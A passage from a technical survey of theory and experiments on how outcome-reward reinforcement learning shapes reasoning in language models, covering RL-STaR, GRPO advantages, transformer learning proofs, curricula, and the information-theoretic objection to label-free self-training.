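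*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses the average log-probability of the known answer over the model's own chains as a lower bound on $\log p_\theta(x)$. The bound falls short by exactly $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(z\mid x,a^*))$, the distance from the model's current distribution over chains to the target. It is therefore tight only if the model already reasons as it would when conditioned on the known answer.

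But the posterior does not separate sound reasoning from luck. In the restaurant example, three of eight responses reach 108. Suppose two of them reason soundly and the third makes two mistakes that cancel. Conditioning on the right answer raises the probability of each from 1/8 to 1/3, so sound and lucky reasoning both become more common, and the ratio between them stays two to one. A second round would change nothing, since every remaining chain reaches 108. If the model could only memorize whole solutions to separate questions, its reasoning would stop improving here, so further improvement depends on reusing steps across questions.

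### The RL-STaR model

Chang and colleagues analyze such reuse in *RL-STaR* (revised September 2026). In their model, every solution has $N$ steps, and each step leads to one of $M$ possible states. For the sum 1+2+3+4, the correct states are 1+2+3+4, then 3+3+4, then 6+4, then 10. Their central assumption is that the process is Markov, meaning the next state depends only on the current one. A language model that has reached 6+4 therefore continues the same way whether it started from 1+2+3+4 or from another sum. What it learns about continuing from 6+4 applies to every solution that passes through that state.

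At step $n$, the parameter $\delta_n$ places the model between random guessing, $\delta_n=0$, and perfection, $\delta_n=1$:

$$P(\text{correct next state})=\frac{1+(M-1)\delta_n}{M},\qquad P(\text{each wrong state})=\frac{1-\delta_n}{M}$$

In each round, the model produces many solutions to the $M$ training questions, and the filter keeps those with the right final state. Chang and colleagues leave out the hints. They also assume exact fitting: after training, the model takes each step exactly as often as it occurs in the kept solutions. Then every $\delta_n$ changes to

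$$\delta_n'=\frac{(M-2)\prod_{k}\delta_k+\prod_{k\ne n}\delta_k+\delta_n}{(M-1)\prod_{k}\delta_k+1}$$

With two steps and two states, this reduces to $\delta'=2\delta/(1+\delta^2)$ if both steps are equally accurate. Starting from $\delta=0.2$, the results are:

| Rounds completed | $\delta$ | Each step correct | Final answer correct | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 60.0% | 52.0% | 31% |
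| 1 | 0.385 | 69.2% | 57.4% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.670 | 83.5% | 72.5% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.925 | 96.2% | 92.8% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.997 | 99.8% | 99.7% | under 0.1% |

At the start, both steps are right with probability $0.6\times0.6=0.36$. Both are wrong with probability $0.4\times0.4=0.16$, but the answer is still right because, with only two states, the second error undoes the first. The filter therefore keeps 52% of all solutions and discards those with exactly one error. The first step is correct in $0.36/0.52=69.2\%$ of the kept solutions, compared with 60% before filtering.

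The rise happens because each step's chance of passing the filter depends on the other step. A correct first step passes 60% of the time, when the second is also correct, while a wrong one passes only 40% of the time, when the second is also wrong. The first round therefore multiplies the odds of a correct step by 60/40, from 1.5 to 2.25. Because both steps are now correct more often, the next round favors correct steps more strongly. The odds square each round, reaching about 5, 26 and 657 in the next three.

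For longer solutions, the outcome depends on how many steps start at chance:

- If every $\delta_n$ is above zero, all of them rise in every round and approach 1. Flawed solutions disappear from the training data.
- If exactly one step is at chance, the others teach it in the first round while staying the same themselves. After that, all of them rise.
- If two or more steps are at chance, nothing changes, however good the other steps are.

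If one step performs no better than chance, it randomizes the state, so the final answer carries no information about any other step. The answer can still carry information about the random step, provided the rest of the chain is reliable enough. If two steps perform at chance, each hides the signal from the other, and the final answer carries no information about any step.

These conditions differ from the rule of thumb that a model must start with above-chance accuracy. In the *RL-STaR* model, the accuracy of the final answer is

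$$J=\frac1M+\frac{M-1}{M}\prod_{n=1}^{N}\delta_n$$

Training succeeds with one step at chance, even though the product is zero and the answers are no better than guesses. Final accuracy is the same with two steps at chance, where training fails, so we cannot tell the two cases apart from final accuracy alone.

Guaranteed improvement can also be very slow. With ten steps, two states and $\delta=0.2$ at every step, each step is again 60% reliable, but its useful signal now has to pass through the other nine. Under the update rule, $\delta$ rises by about 0.0000005 in the first round and takes roughly 50,000 rounds to approach 1, compared with four rounds when there are only two steps.

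### Tests on GPT-2, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Phi-3-mini

Chang and colleagues tested these predictions on three language models, which they changed to fit the theory. They erased the original weights, trained the networks on solutions with a chosen error rate, gave each network only the current state as input, and restricted its outputs to valid states. The tests therefore show how well the equations describe neural networks that learn from filtered data, but not whether the step accuracies of a normally pretrained model meet the theorem's conditions.

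One task was to pair up the digits of two three-digit binary strings ($N=3$, $M=64$). Another was to convert a number from 0 to 7 into binary ($N=3$, $M=8$). In the second task, $\delta$ started at 0.2 or 0.4. At 0.2, the formula gives a starting accuracy of 13.2%, barely above the 12.5% expected from guessing. Accuracy rose roughly as predicted for all three models, and the share of flawed solutions in the training data fell.

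The networks learned faster than the theory predicts because they gave the most frequent steps, which were usually correct, more probability than those steps had in the data. The sampling temperature, which controls how random the outputs are, also affected speed. Lowering it from the default of 0.5 sped up learning, and raising it slowed learning.

This departure from exact fitting was most visible when some steps started at chance. With one such step, GPT-2 came close to perfect accuracy, as predicted, but the other steps improved in the first round, when the theory predicted no change. With two such steps, accuracy did not approach its maximum, also as predicted, but it still rose. The steps that had started above chance became nearly perfect, although the theorem predicts no change in any step. Part of the gain came from the network making its most common choices even more often, a mechanism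 the equations leave out.

### When the answer bypasses the steps

A real language model can look back at the question when it writes the answer, which breaks the Markov assumption. Chang and colleagues worked through the two-step case in which the second step depends on both the question and the first step. Every kept solution ends in the right answer, so after one round the model gives that answer whatever the first step was. All its solutions then pass the filter, so the first step stops improving. With $\delta=0.2$, accuracy reaches 100% while 31% of the solutions still contain a wrong step.

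They reply that real models approximately satisfy the Markov property, because each step of a chain of thought usually depends on only a few recent ones. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) found that this varies by task when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle with answer-only rewards (*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*). They cut off the chain of thought at each token, made the model answer at once, and measured how much the probability of its final answer differed from that after the full chain. A score near zero means the model had effectively settled on the answer before it began to reason.

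The score fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. On 17 tasks, the answer also became harder for a second model to work out from the reasoning alone. On the tasks where both measures ended low, accuracy improved about as much when Yu and colleagues trained the model to answer without reasoning as it did with reasoning. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy gained more than 50 points. This fits the bypass explanation, in which the reward puts little pressure on the steps if a model can learn to answer directly. Adding rewards for the two measures improved them without lowering accuracy.

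During training, a model's reasoning can become less consistent with its answers even if accuracy improves. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports that in a run on questions with images, accuracy rose from 51% to 54%, and the share of responses whose reasoning was inconsistent with their answer rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140.

### Does correct reasoning win on average?

A more general theorem does without the Markov assumption and the fixed steps. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues call a chain of thought correct if it is logically accurate and complete. Let $p_c$ be the share of correct chains. Correct chains reach the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and flawed chains with probability $\beta$. With large groups, the average GRPO advantages are

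$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{correct}]=\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},\qquad \mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{flawed}]=-\frac{p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $\alpha>\beta$, training favors correct chains on average. This is the covariance rule for traits, applied to correct reasoning. For example, with $p_c=0.3$, $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.2$, correct chains have an average advantage of about 1.00 and flawed chains about −0.43.

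The theorem gives much less protection when there is a shortcut. Take the task of simplifying 16/64. Crossing out the two sixes gives 1/4, which is right, although the method is nonsense. Suppose a model does this half the time. In the other half it divides both numbers by 16, with an arithmetic slip in one attempt out of five. The mean reward is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the advantages are:

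| Reasoning | Share of responses | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides correctly | 40% | 1 | +0.33 |
| Divides with a slip | 10% | 0 | −3.00 |
| Crosses out the sixes | 50% | 1 | +0.33 |

By the strict definition, $\alpha=1$. The flawed chains are the slips and the crossings-out, so $\beta=0.5/0.6\approx0.83$. The condition holds, and flawed chains have a negative average advantage of −0.22. But this penalty comes entirely from the slips, and training reinforces crossing out as strongly as correct division. If the slips disappear and the ratio of correct division to crossing out stays the same, correct reasoning grows from 40% to 44% of responses and then stops, because $\beta$ has reached 1, the same as $\alpha$.

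If we instead compare the two methods, counting a slip as part of the sound one, the shortcut succeeds more often. Now $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=1$, so division has an average advantage of −0.33 and crossing out has +0.33, and training favors the wrong method. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their condition can fail when pretraining has left a model with biases that happen to give right answers, and that training may then reinforce incorrect reasoning.

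To see what happens in practice, they trained Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO, an open GRPO-style recipe, and used a smaller reasoning model to judge the chains of thought. Among correct answers, the share with sound reasoning rose from the first training steps onward. After 180 steps, nearly all answers to the easier questions were right, but a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning.

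*FAPO* (2025) reports less encouraging results. Across several models, 20% to 40% of correct responses contained flawed reasoning before training, and in a training run the share stayed near 30% as accuracy improved. Sound reasoning still becomes more common in such a run. If accuracy doubles from 40% to 80%, for instance, correct responses with sound reasoning rise from 28% to 56% of the total, while those with flawed reasoning rise from 12% to 24%. We would expect this constant ratio if training reinforced all correct responses equally, but *RL-STaR* predicts a steep fall in flawed solutions. Both studies used language models as judges, so different standards could explain some of the disagreement.

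Whether the steps improve also depends on the type of question. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found that, on questions the model failed to learn, the reasoning in its correct responses was poor at the start and barely improved during training. On GSM8K's easier problems, *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) found that steps became more coherent with one another, especially where the final answer went from wrong to right. However, coherent steps can still form an invalid argument.

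Rewarding the reasoning directly can remove errors that checking the final answer misses. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) scored solutions against a rubric and reduced unsupported jumps to the right answer from 175 cases to 50. Unlike rewarding only final answers, this method requires a judge of the reasoning.

### Other assumptions and objections

In *RL-STaR*, every solution has the same number of steps. Chang and colleagues say that their analysis does not cover correct solutions of different lengths, so it cannot explain why R1-Zero's responses grew longer or why the model began to check its work. Wen and colleagues suggest that their theorem could explain the growth in length, because it also applies with "long" in place of "correct" if long chains succeed more often than short ones.

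If we fix the length of the chain, we also miss how easy problems prepare a model for hard ones, as short sums did for longer ones in STaR. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes this kind of progress to the fact that the chance of success falls exponentially with the length of a chain. If steps are independent and 90% reliable, a model solves a ten-step problem 35% of the time and a thirty-step problem 4% of the time. Practice that raises reliability to 95% raises these rates to 60% and 21%. The model now solves the longer problem often enough to learn from it, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

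A second simplification is that all wrong states at a given step are equally likely, whereas real models make some mistakes more often than others. Chang and colleagues tried unequal errors and found faster learning than with equal ones, but in their test every wrong state was still less likely than under random guessing. The result changes if the wrong state is more likely than the correct one. In the two-step example, suppose each step is correct only 40% of the time. Then $\delta=-0.2$, which the theorem excludes, and the same formula gives −0.385, −0.670, −0.925 and −0.997. Accuracy rises from 52% to 99.7% exactly as before, so checking answers cannot distinguish the two runs, but the model ends up making two canceling mistakes almost every time.

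The theorems also don't account for the shared parameters of a neural network. In *RL-STaR*, each step has its own table of probabilities, and the training set includes every possible question, so there are no new questions to generalize to. Wen and colleagues' theorem concerns one prompt at a time, and they note that its guarantee doesn't extend beyond the training prompts. Sharing parameters across questions can favor sound reasoning. For example, crossing out a common digit works for 16/64 but turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. If a model has to use one method for ten fractions and this shortcut works for only one, the shortcut succeeds 10% of the time, compared with 80% for division. But a network that can recognize 16/64 may keep the shortcut for that fraction alone. Settling which of these happens takes proofs about actual architectures.

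Finally, the filter works only if it checks against the right answers. Suppose the key in the two-step example is wrong for both questions. With $\delta=0.2$, the filter keeps only solutions with exactly one error, which is equally likely to be in either step. After one round, both steps are at chance, and correcting the key does not restart learning. Under the assumption of equal errors, a large enough majority vote could safely replace the key, because the right answer is always the most common one as long as every $\delta_n$ is above zero (by 52% to 48% in this example). If some mistakes are more likely than others, a wrong answer can win the vote.

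## What has been proved about transformers learning to reason from outcome rewards

Most language models are transformers, networks that compute each next token from a combination of the earlier tokens, weighted by a mechanism called attention. Several recent proofs analyze gradient descent in small transformers, or in simplified versions of them, and give conditions under which rewarding outcomes teaches a model to reason step by step. In *RL-STaR*, the training set contains every possible question, while some newer proofs also cover questions that need more steps than any in training.

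### Learning to follow a chain

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task that requires intermediate steps. The prompt lists, in arbitrary order, the links of two separate chains of $n$ points each, such as 3→1→6→4 and 5→2→8→7. It ends with a starting point, say 3. The model has to name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point, in this case 4. It writes one point at a time and stops when it reaches the end of either chain. The reward is 1 for stopping at 4 and 0 for stopping at 7.

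Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this task at every chain length if it has to answer immediately. A single layer is enough if the model can write the points in between before answering. The direct method is to walk forward along the chain, but a model that wanders back and forth for thousands of steps earns nearly as much reward, as long as it rarely leaves the right chain.

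The main theorem concerns a one-layer linear transformer, which leaves out the usual normalization of the attention weights. At the start, the model treats all points alike, is somewhat more likely to step forward than backward, and has some chance of switching chains. Training follows the exact average gradient and changes only the attention. Suppose a share $c$ of the training questions start within a fixed number of steps of the end. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that each step becomes a forward step with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ after a training time of

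$$t=O\left(\frac{n^2}{c\,\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

This holds from any starting point, even one farther from the end than any in training. A whole walk of $n$ steps is reliable only if $\varepsilon$ is well below $1/n$, so the bound grows like $n^4$, which is still polynomial. The theorem also requires the remaining training questions to start far from the end, with none at intermediate distances. This requirement is probably an artifact of the proof, since training also worked with intermediate questions in experiments.

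If training includes no short questions, however, meaning that every question starts more than a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behavior stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with $n$.

The proof divides walks by whether they include a long jump, meaning a move that changes the distance to the end by two or more. After such a jump, symmetry makes the two chain ends equally likely. If $h$ is the chance of at least one long jump and $\bar S$ is the chance of success without one, the overall chance of success is

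$$S=(1-h)\,\bar S+\tfrac12\,h$$

In a simplified example, the model steps forward 90% of the time and makes a long jump otherwise. From $k$ steps away, it succeeds with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac12(0.9)^k$. Raising the 90% to 91% increases this probability by 0.012 from three steps away, but by only 0.000000003 from 200 steps away. Short questions therefore supply nearly all the gradient. Because the model uses the same few attention parameters everywhere, what it learns near the end of a chain also applies far from it.

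Training also favors the direct route. Each backward step lengthens the walk and gives the model another chance to jump to a different chain, so training makes these steps rarer. This is why the theorem assumes that the model sometimes jumps at first. A model that never jumped could step back and forth along its chain and still earn the full reward, so training would not favor a shorter route.

Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained one-layer linear transformers without most of these assumptions, using sampled rewards and small random initial weights. With 12 points per chain and training questions that started at every distance from the end, the model answered 99.3% of test questions correctly and took the direct route on 94.2%. When all training questions started within four steps of the end, the model solved every test question by the direct route, including those that needed eleven steps.

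### The gap between easy and hard questions

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, studied how far apart in difficulty easy and hard questions can be. They used REINFORCE to train a one-layer transformer with standard normalized attention on final answers. The task is to apply $L$ operations to a starting state in the right order. The model can already apply a single operation, so it only has to learn which one to apply next.

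Let $\Delta$ be the probability of the correct next state minus that of an unrelated one. Once the model clearly prefers the correct operation to the others in the prompt, its success rate above chance is about $\Delta^L$, and the gradient is proportional to

$$\Delta^L(1-\Delta)$$

At $\Delta=0.9$, this is 0.059 for five operations and 0.0005 for fifty. Longer prompts also spread attention over more operations, which lowers $\Delta$. If training uses only long questions, the initial gradient is exponentially small in $L$. Short questions have a usable gradient from the start, but it shrinks as $\Delta$ approaches 1 and there is little left to correct.

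Progress is smooth if longer questions begin to contribute to learning before shorter ones stop. Huang, Wen and colleagues prove that this happens when each length in the training set is a moderate multiple of the one before. With much larger multiples, the model masters one length, stays near chance on the next for a long time, and then improves abruptly. These plateaus are longer by a factor that grows as a power of the number of states, but total training time remains polynomial.

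In the chain-following theorem, by contrast, training needs no intermediate questions. One difference is that its prompt always lists every link, so a more distant start does not spread attention over a longer prompt. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) proves a polynomial bound for another task by making problems deeper in stages or by gradually removing hints.

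### When long solutions are rare

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where good solutions are present but rare in the pretraining data. The task is to find the parity of $d$ bits, which is their product when each bit is written as +1 or −1. A share $p$ of the training examples give the running products $x_1$, $x_1x_2$, $x_1x_2x_3$ and so on up to the full product. The other examples give only the final answer.

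The long solutions are easy to learn, because each entry is the previous one multiplied by one more bit. The short ones are very hard to learn, because any incomplete set of the bits carries no information about the product of all $d$, so a model that uses only some of them predicts no better than chance. During pretraining, the model therefore learns to write correct long solutions and to guess when it answers at once. It also learns how common each kind is. When sampled, it writes a long solution with probability $p$, and its accuracy is $p+(1-p)/2=(1+p)/2$.

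The model does worse with greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token. When $p=0.25$, the first token equals $x_1$ in all long solutions and in half of the short ones, so its probability is $0.25+0.375=0.625$, and the model chooses it. Given that first token, the model continues with probability $0.25/0.625=0.4$ and stops with probability 0.6. It therefore stops after copying the first bit, which equals the parity only half the time. Continuing is more probable than stopping only when $p$ exceeds 1/3.

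More pretraining doesn't fix this, because next-token prediction trains a model to match the mixture in the data. With 50 bits and $p=0.25$, greedy accuracy was still at chance after about ten million training sequences.

Reinforcement learning changes the mixture. Suppose long solutions always succeed and short ones succeed half the time. If we keep only the successful responses and train on them, as in STaR, the new share of long solutions is

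$$p'=\frac{p}{p+\tfrac12(1-p)}=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

The odds $p/(1-p)$ double in every round. With 50 bits and a starting share of 1%, this gives:

| Rounds completed | Long solutions | Accuracy when sampling | Greedy accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 50.5% | 50% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3.9% | 51.9% | 50% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 13.9% | 57.0% | 50% | 7.8 |
| 5 | 24.4% | 62.2% | 50% | 13.0 |
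| 6 | 39.3% | 69.6% | 100% | 20.2 |
| 8 | 72.1% | 86.1% | 100% | 36.3 |
| 10 | 91.2% | 95.6% | 100% | 45.7 |

Greedy accuracy jumps in the sixth round, when the share of long solutions passes 1/3, although accuracy under sampling rises by only seven points. Someone who watched only greedy accuracy would see no progress for five rounds and then a sudden new ability.

Responses also grow about thirtyfold in length because long responses succeed more often, although the reward does not depend on length. Each round multiplies the odds of a long response by the success rate of long responses divided by that of short ones. If long responses succeeded 60% of the time instead of always, the factor would be 1.2 instead of 2, and the same growth would take almost four times as many rounds. If short responses succeeded more often than long ones, responses would get shorter.

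This may explain why R1-Zero's responses grew longer. Even a small transformer can represent parity in a single step, but learning to do so is difficult. The more common explanation, that long chains of thought let a transformer compute things it could not compute in one pass, therefore cannot be the reason they help with parity.

The theorem of Tsilivis and colleagues applies to a series of linear predictors rather than a transformer. It assumes a reward that checks every entry of a long solution, so it does not prove that checking final answers is enough. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of $(1-p)/p$, and the total training time is polynomial in $d$ as long as $p$ is not exponentially small.

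In experiments with real transformers, rewarding only the final answer also worked with REINFORCE and GRPO, but STaR became unstable when sampling was very random. Starting reinforcement learning too early in pretraining sometimes made responses longer without making them correct.

### When a wrong step has the advantage

In both the chain and the parity task, good steps have higher success rates from the beginning. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, examine what happens when they don't. They replace the transformer with a model that has a fixed set of skills and chooses one at each of $S$ steps. In long addition, for instance, one skill could be adding two digits and a carry. Training changes only the choices. For skill $j$ at step $s$, they define the task-advantage ratio

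$$\rho_{s,j}=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid j\text{ chosen at step }s)}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{another skill chosen at step }s)}$$

When training uses only successful responses, the average change in the model's score for that skill is proportional to

$$P(j\mid\text{success})\,\big(1-P(j)\big)\left(1-\frac1{\rho_{s,j}}\right)$$

The model becomes more likely to choose the skill if $\rho>1$ and less likely if $\rho<1$. This is the covariance rule for traits, applied to a single decision.

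The positive theorem assumes that the correct skill at each step has a ratio of at least $1+\alpha$ and that every other skill has a ratio below 1. It assumes this for every policy that chooses the correct skills at least as often as the base model does. Under this assumption, the number of updates grows with $S^2$ and with $1+1/\alpha$, apart from a logarithmic factor. It also grows as the base model's probability of choosing the correct skills falls.

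The size of $\alpha$ depends on how much a partly correct solution helps. If each mistake multiplies the chance of success by $\lambda$, then $\alpha$ is at least $(1-\lambda)/\lambda$, however long the solution is. With $\lambda=1/2$, a correct choice at least doubles the chance of success.

Barzilai and colleagues contrast this with a version of parity in which only some of the bits count and the model must learn which ones. Any wrong selection of bits gives the right answer half the time, so a correct decision about one bit helps only if all the others are correct too. For a model that selects bits at random, $\alpha=1/2^{d-1}$, or about two millionths with 20 bits. The model would have to find the steps by trial and error, whereas parity was learnable for Tsilivis and colleagues because pretraining had included demonstrations of them.

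A wrong skill can also have the advantage. Suppose the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the response is two tokens, each 1 or 2. A checker always accepts the response 1, 1. It accepts 2, 2 only when the prompt is 1, and it rejects everything else. The base model writes 1 with probability $p$ at each step, whatever the prompt.

A response that starts with 1 passes with probability $p$, and one that starts with 2 passes with probability $(1-p)/2$. The ratio of the first probability to the second is $2p/(1-p)$, which exceeds 1 only if $p>1/3$. At $p=0.4$, starting with 1 succeeds 40% of the time and starting with 2 succeeds 30% of the time, and training leads to perfect accuracy. At $p=0.3$, the rates are 30% and 35%, so training favors 2 and accuracy ends at 50%. The two base models have nearly the same accuracy, 34% and 33.5%, and the reward rises during training in both cases.

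A tabular policy would avoid this failure because it has separate probabilities for each prompt, and only the response 1, 1 earns a reward after prompt 2. In the model of Barzilai and colleagues, both prompts use the same parameters, so rewarding 2, 2 on the other prompt ruins performance on prompt 2. In the chain task, shared parameters let the model apply what it learns from short walks to long ones, but they can also lead a model to apply a shortcut to questions where the shortcut fails.

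### What the proofs require

The three main results make different demands on pretraining and on the data:

| | What the pretrained model must do | What the training data must provide | What training changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran-Milo and colleagues | Step forward more often than backward | Enough questions a few steps from the end | The direction of each step |
| Tsilivis and colleagues | Write long solutions correctly, if rarely | Long solutions in the pretraining data that are not exponentially rare | The share of long solutions |
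| Barzilai and colleagues | Choose correct skills often enough to give them the advantage | Problems on which partly correct solutions help | The choice of skill at each step |

In each of these models, training strengthens an existing weak tendency to take the correct step rather than teaching an entirely new operation. A starting share of 1% is enough in the parity task, but 30% is too low in the two-token example because a competing strategy succeeds more often. How often the model initially takes a correct step therefore matters less than how that step's success rate compares with that of the alternatives.

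Easy questions help make this comparison clearer because they have fewer other steps that can hide the effect of a correct step. In the parity task, all questions have the same length. Easy questions are unnecessary there because the model already completes long solutions reliably once it begins them.

A model can also learn to solve longer problems without a reward if its solutions are already reliable. In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer first on worked solutions and then on its own solutions. They proved that each stage makes the model accurate on problems twice as long as those it trained on.

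### Tests on language models

The importance of easy questions in training has the most direct support in real models. Ran-Milo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO to find the value of one variable in a shuffled system of equations. Every value was 0 or 1, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. On questions that required a chain of 14 dependencies, the model reached 52.9% after training on such questions alone and 96.2% after training on a mixture of difficulties. It still reached 91.6% when the mixture left out the hardest questions. The corresponding accuracies for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct were 50.2%, 99.3% and 98.6%.

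A mixture is also more varied, so they compared two Qwen runs with three difficulty levels each. The run trained on levels 5, 10 and 15 scored 96.8% on the hardest questions, while the run trained on levels 13, 14 and 15 scored 52.9%, so variety alone doesn't explain the benefit. Contrary to the theory, training the language models only on very simple questions did not prepare them for the hardest ones, although it was enough for the one-layer transformer.

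Multiplication gave similar results in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct exceeded 90% within 100 steps when trained on three- or four-digit numbers, but stayed at zero for 1,000 steps when trained on five-digit numbers alone. With a mixture of closely spaced lengths, such as three to nine digits, longer multiplications became learnable one after another. With wider gaps, such as three, six and nine digits, progress on the next length stalled for a long time, and performance on the longest stayed at zero.

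These results concern which questions are in the training set. Presenting the easy ones first seems to add little. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) trained several small models on arithmetic and logic puzzles, either in order of difficulty or in random order, with the same number of updates. After training on arithmetic problems with one to five steps, Llama3.2-3B improved its accuracy on problems with at least 11 steps from 44% to 87% with either order. In a random mixture, the easy questions already provide most of the early gradient, so presenting them first may make little difference.

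The parity result has more limited support. Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K with full solutions for only 5% of the examples. Reinforcement learning then quickly brought it to the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on full solutions throughout, and its responses grew longer, as predicted. But the researchers created the mixture of long and short solutions, so the test does not show that ordinary pretraining data have this structure. Accuracy and length later rose beyond that level, with solutions unlike those in the fine-tuning data. The theory does not cover this phase.

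Tsilivis and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models from scratch on multiplication. For five-digit numbers, reinforcement learning raised greedy accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. It failed for seven-digit numbers when 10% of the examples had full solutions, because pretraining had not taught the model to carry out the long method at all.

Barzilai and colleagues tested their theory only in simulations. For a real model, one could estimate a step's advantage by sampling many continuations after it and after its alternatives, then comparing their success rates. If such estimates on a base model predicted which habits training would strengthen, they would connect the theory to practice much more closely than the existing tests do.

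A proof for large models would also have to let the skills change. Most of these analyses keep them fixed, whereas ordinary training updates all parameters together, so an update that improves the choice of a step could damage the model's ability to carry it out. The proof would need a broader notion of difficulty too. In the proofs about easy and hard questions, a harder question is just a longer one. Hard mathematics problems may instead require a rare technique or a search among several plans, and practice on short problems might never exercise the skills they require.

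## The objection that a model cannot learn anything from itself

Almost all of the transformer proofs rely on a reward that checks the result. Label-free training has no such check, and a well-known argument concludes that it cannot work:

1. Processing data cannot add information about the world.
2. Label-free training only processes what the model and its prompts already contain.
3. Better reasoning requires more information.
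4. Therefore, label-free training cannot improve reasoning.

The objection's conclusion conflicts with the gains from TTRL and Intuitor. The survey by Yang and colleagues also describes majority-vote training that at first improved even the quality of the model's votes. Either one of the objection's premises is false, or the gains came from outside the model.

### The data-processing inequality

The first premise is a theorem. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the average number of bits by which learning $Y$ reduces our uncertainty about $X$. Suppose we compute $Z$ from $Y$, perhaps with random choices that have nothing to do with $X$. Then

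$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y)$$

The proof splits the information in $Y$ and $Z$ together in two ways:

$$I(X;Y)+I(X;Z\mid Y)=I(X;Z)+I(X;Y\mid Z)$$

Once we know $Y$, we learn nothing more about $X$ from $Z$, so the second term is zero. The last term cannot be negative, so the inequality follows.

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) applies this to training. Let $X$ be the truth about a task and $Z_t$ the model after round $t$. If a round uses only the model's own outputs, the model cannot gain information about $X$: $I(X;Z_{t+1})\le I(X;Z_t)$. If the round also uses prompts $Q$ from outside, the bound becomes $I(X;Z_{t+1})\le I(X;Z_t,Q)$. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves the first bound for loops in which the model writes its own questions.

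The theorem does rule out learning a fact that the model has no information about. Suppose a private phone number consists of seven random digits and appears in neither the training data nor the prompts. The model's chance of guessing it is one in ten million, and label-free training cannot change that. Training on its majority vote could make the model give the same number every time, but that number would be no more likely to be right. To learn the phone number, the model needs $\log_2 10^7\approx23.3$ bits of information from an outside source.

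Li and colleagues go further and predict collapse, because each round loses some information through finite samples and imperfect optimization. In one experiment, they repeatedly trained a judge model on its own verdicts. Each round, it accepted fewer of the same responses, until it rejected nearly all of them.

The loss is easiest to calculate for pure copying. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, measure diversity as the chance that two random outputs differ. If each generation copies the frequencies in $N$ samples from the previous one, it loses a fraction $1/N$ of the diversity on average. With ten samples per generation, 12% remains after 20 generations. Even with unlimited samples, copying can at best reproduce the same model.

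Majority-vote training makes some answers more likely at the expense of others, instead of copying all samples equally. This alone does not determine whether accuracy rises or falls.

### Better answers without new facts

The third premise is the weak one. A model can have learned the rules of multiplication but apply them unreliably, getting only 60% of products right. The question and the rules determine the answer, so they already contain all the information about it. The limit set by the inequality is therefore at its maximum before training begins, and it does not prevent training from raising accuracy to 100%.

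Training a model with an answer key for arithmetic works, even though the key follows from the questions and the rules and so adds no information in this sense. If the third premise were true, the key would be useless too.

Accuracy can also improve on questions of fact, because a single response may carry less information than the parameters contain. Suppose half the questions in a yes-or-no set have the answer yes, and a model answers each question correctly 60% of the time. One response carries only 0.029 bits of information about the correct answer. The model's probabilities carry a full bit, because the more probable answer is always correct. Training the model to give its more probable answer every time raises accuracy to 100% without adding any information to the parameters.

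In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang and colleagues therefore call self-improvement "a computational phenomenon rather than a statistical one". They suggest that models contain hidden knowledge that training makes easier to access. The leading account of how this happens is sharpening, in which training moves probability toward the responses the model already rates highest.

Zenil and colleagues illustrate the difference between having information and having access to it. A list of $n$ positions contains a single 1, and its location is the unknown. The full list settles the question, but someone who has time to check only $b$ positions learns

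$$\log_2 n-\frac{n-b}{n}\log_2(n-b)$$

bits on average. With 1,024 positions, checking half of them gives 5.5 bits and checking them all gives 10. More computation gives access to more of the information, while the total stays at 10 bits.

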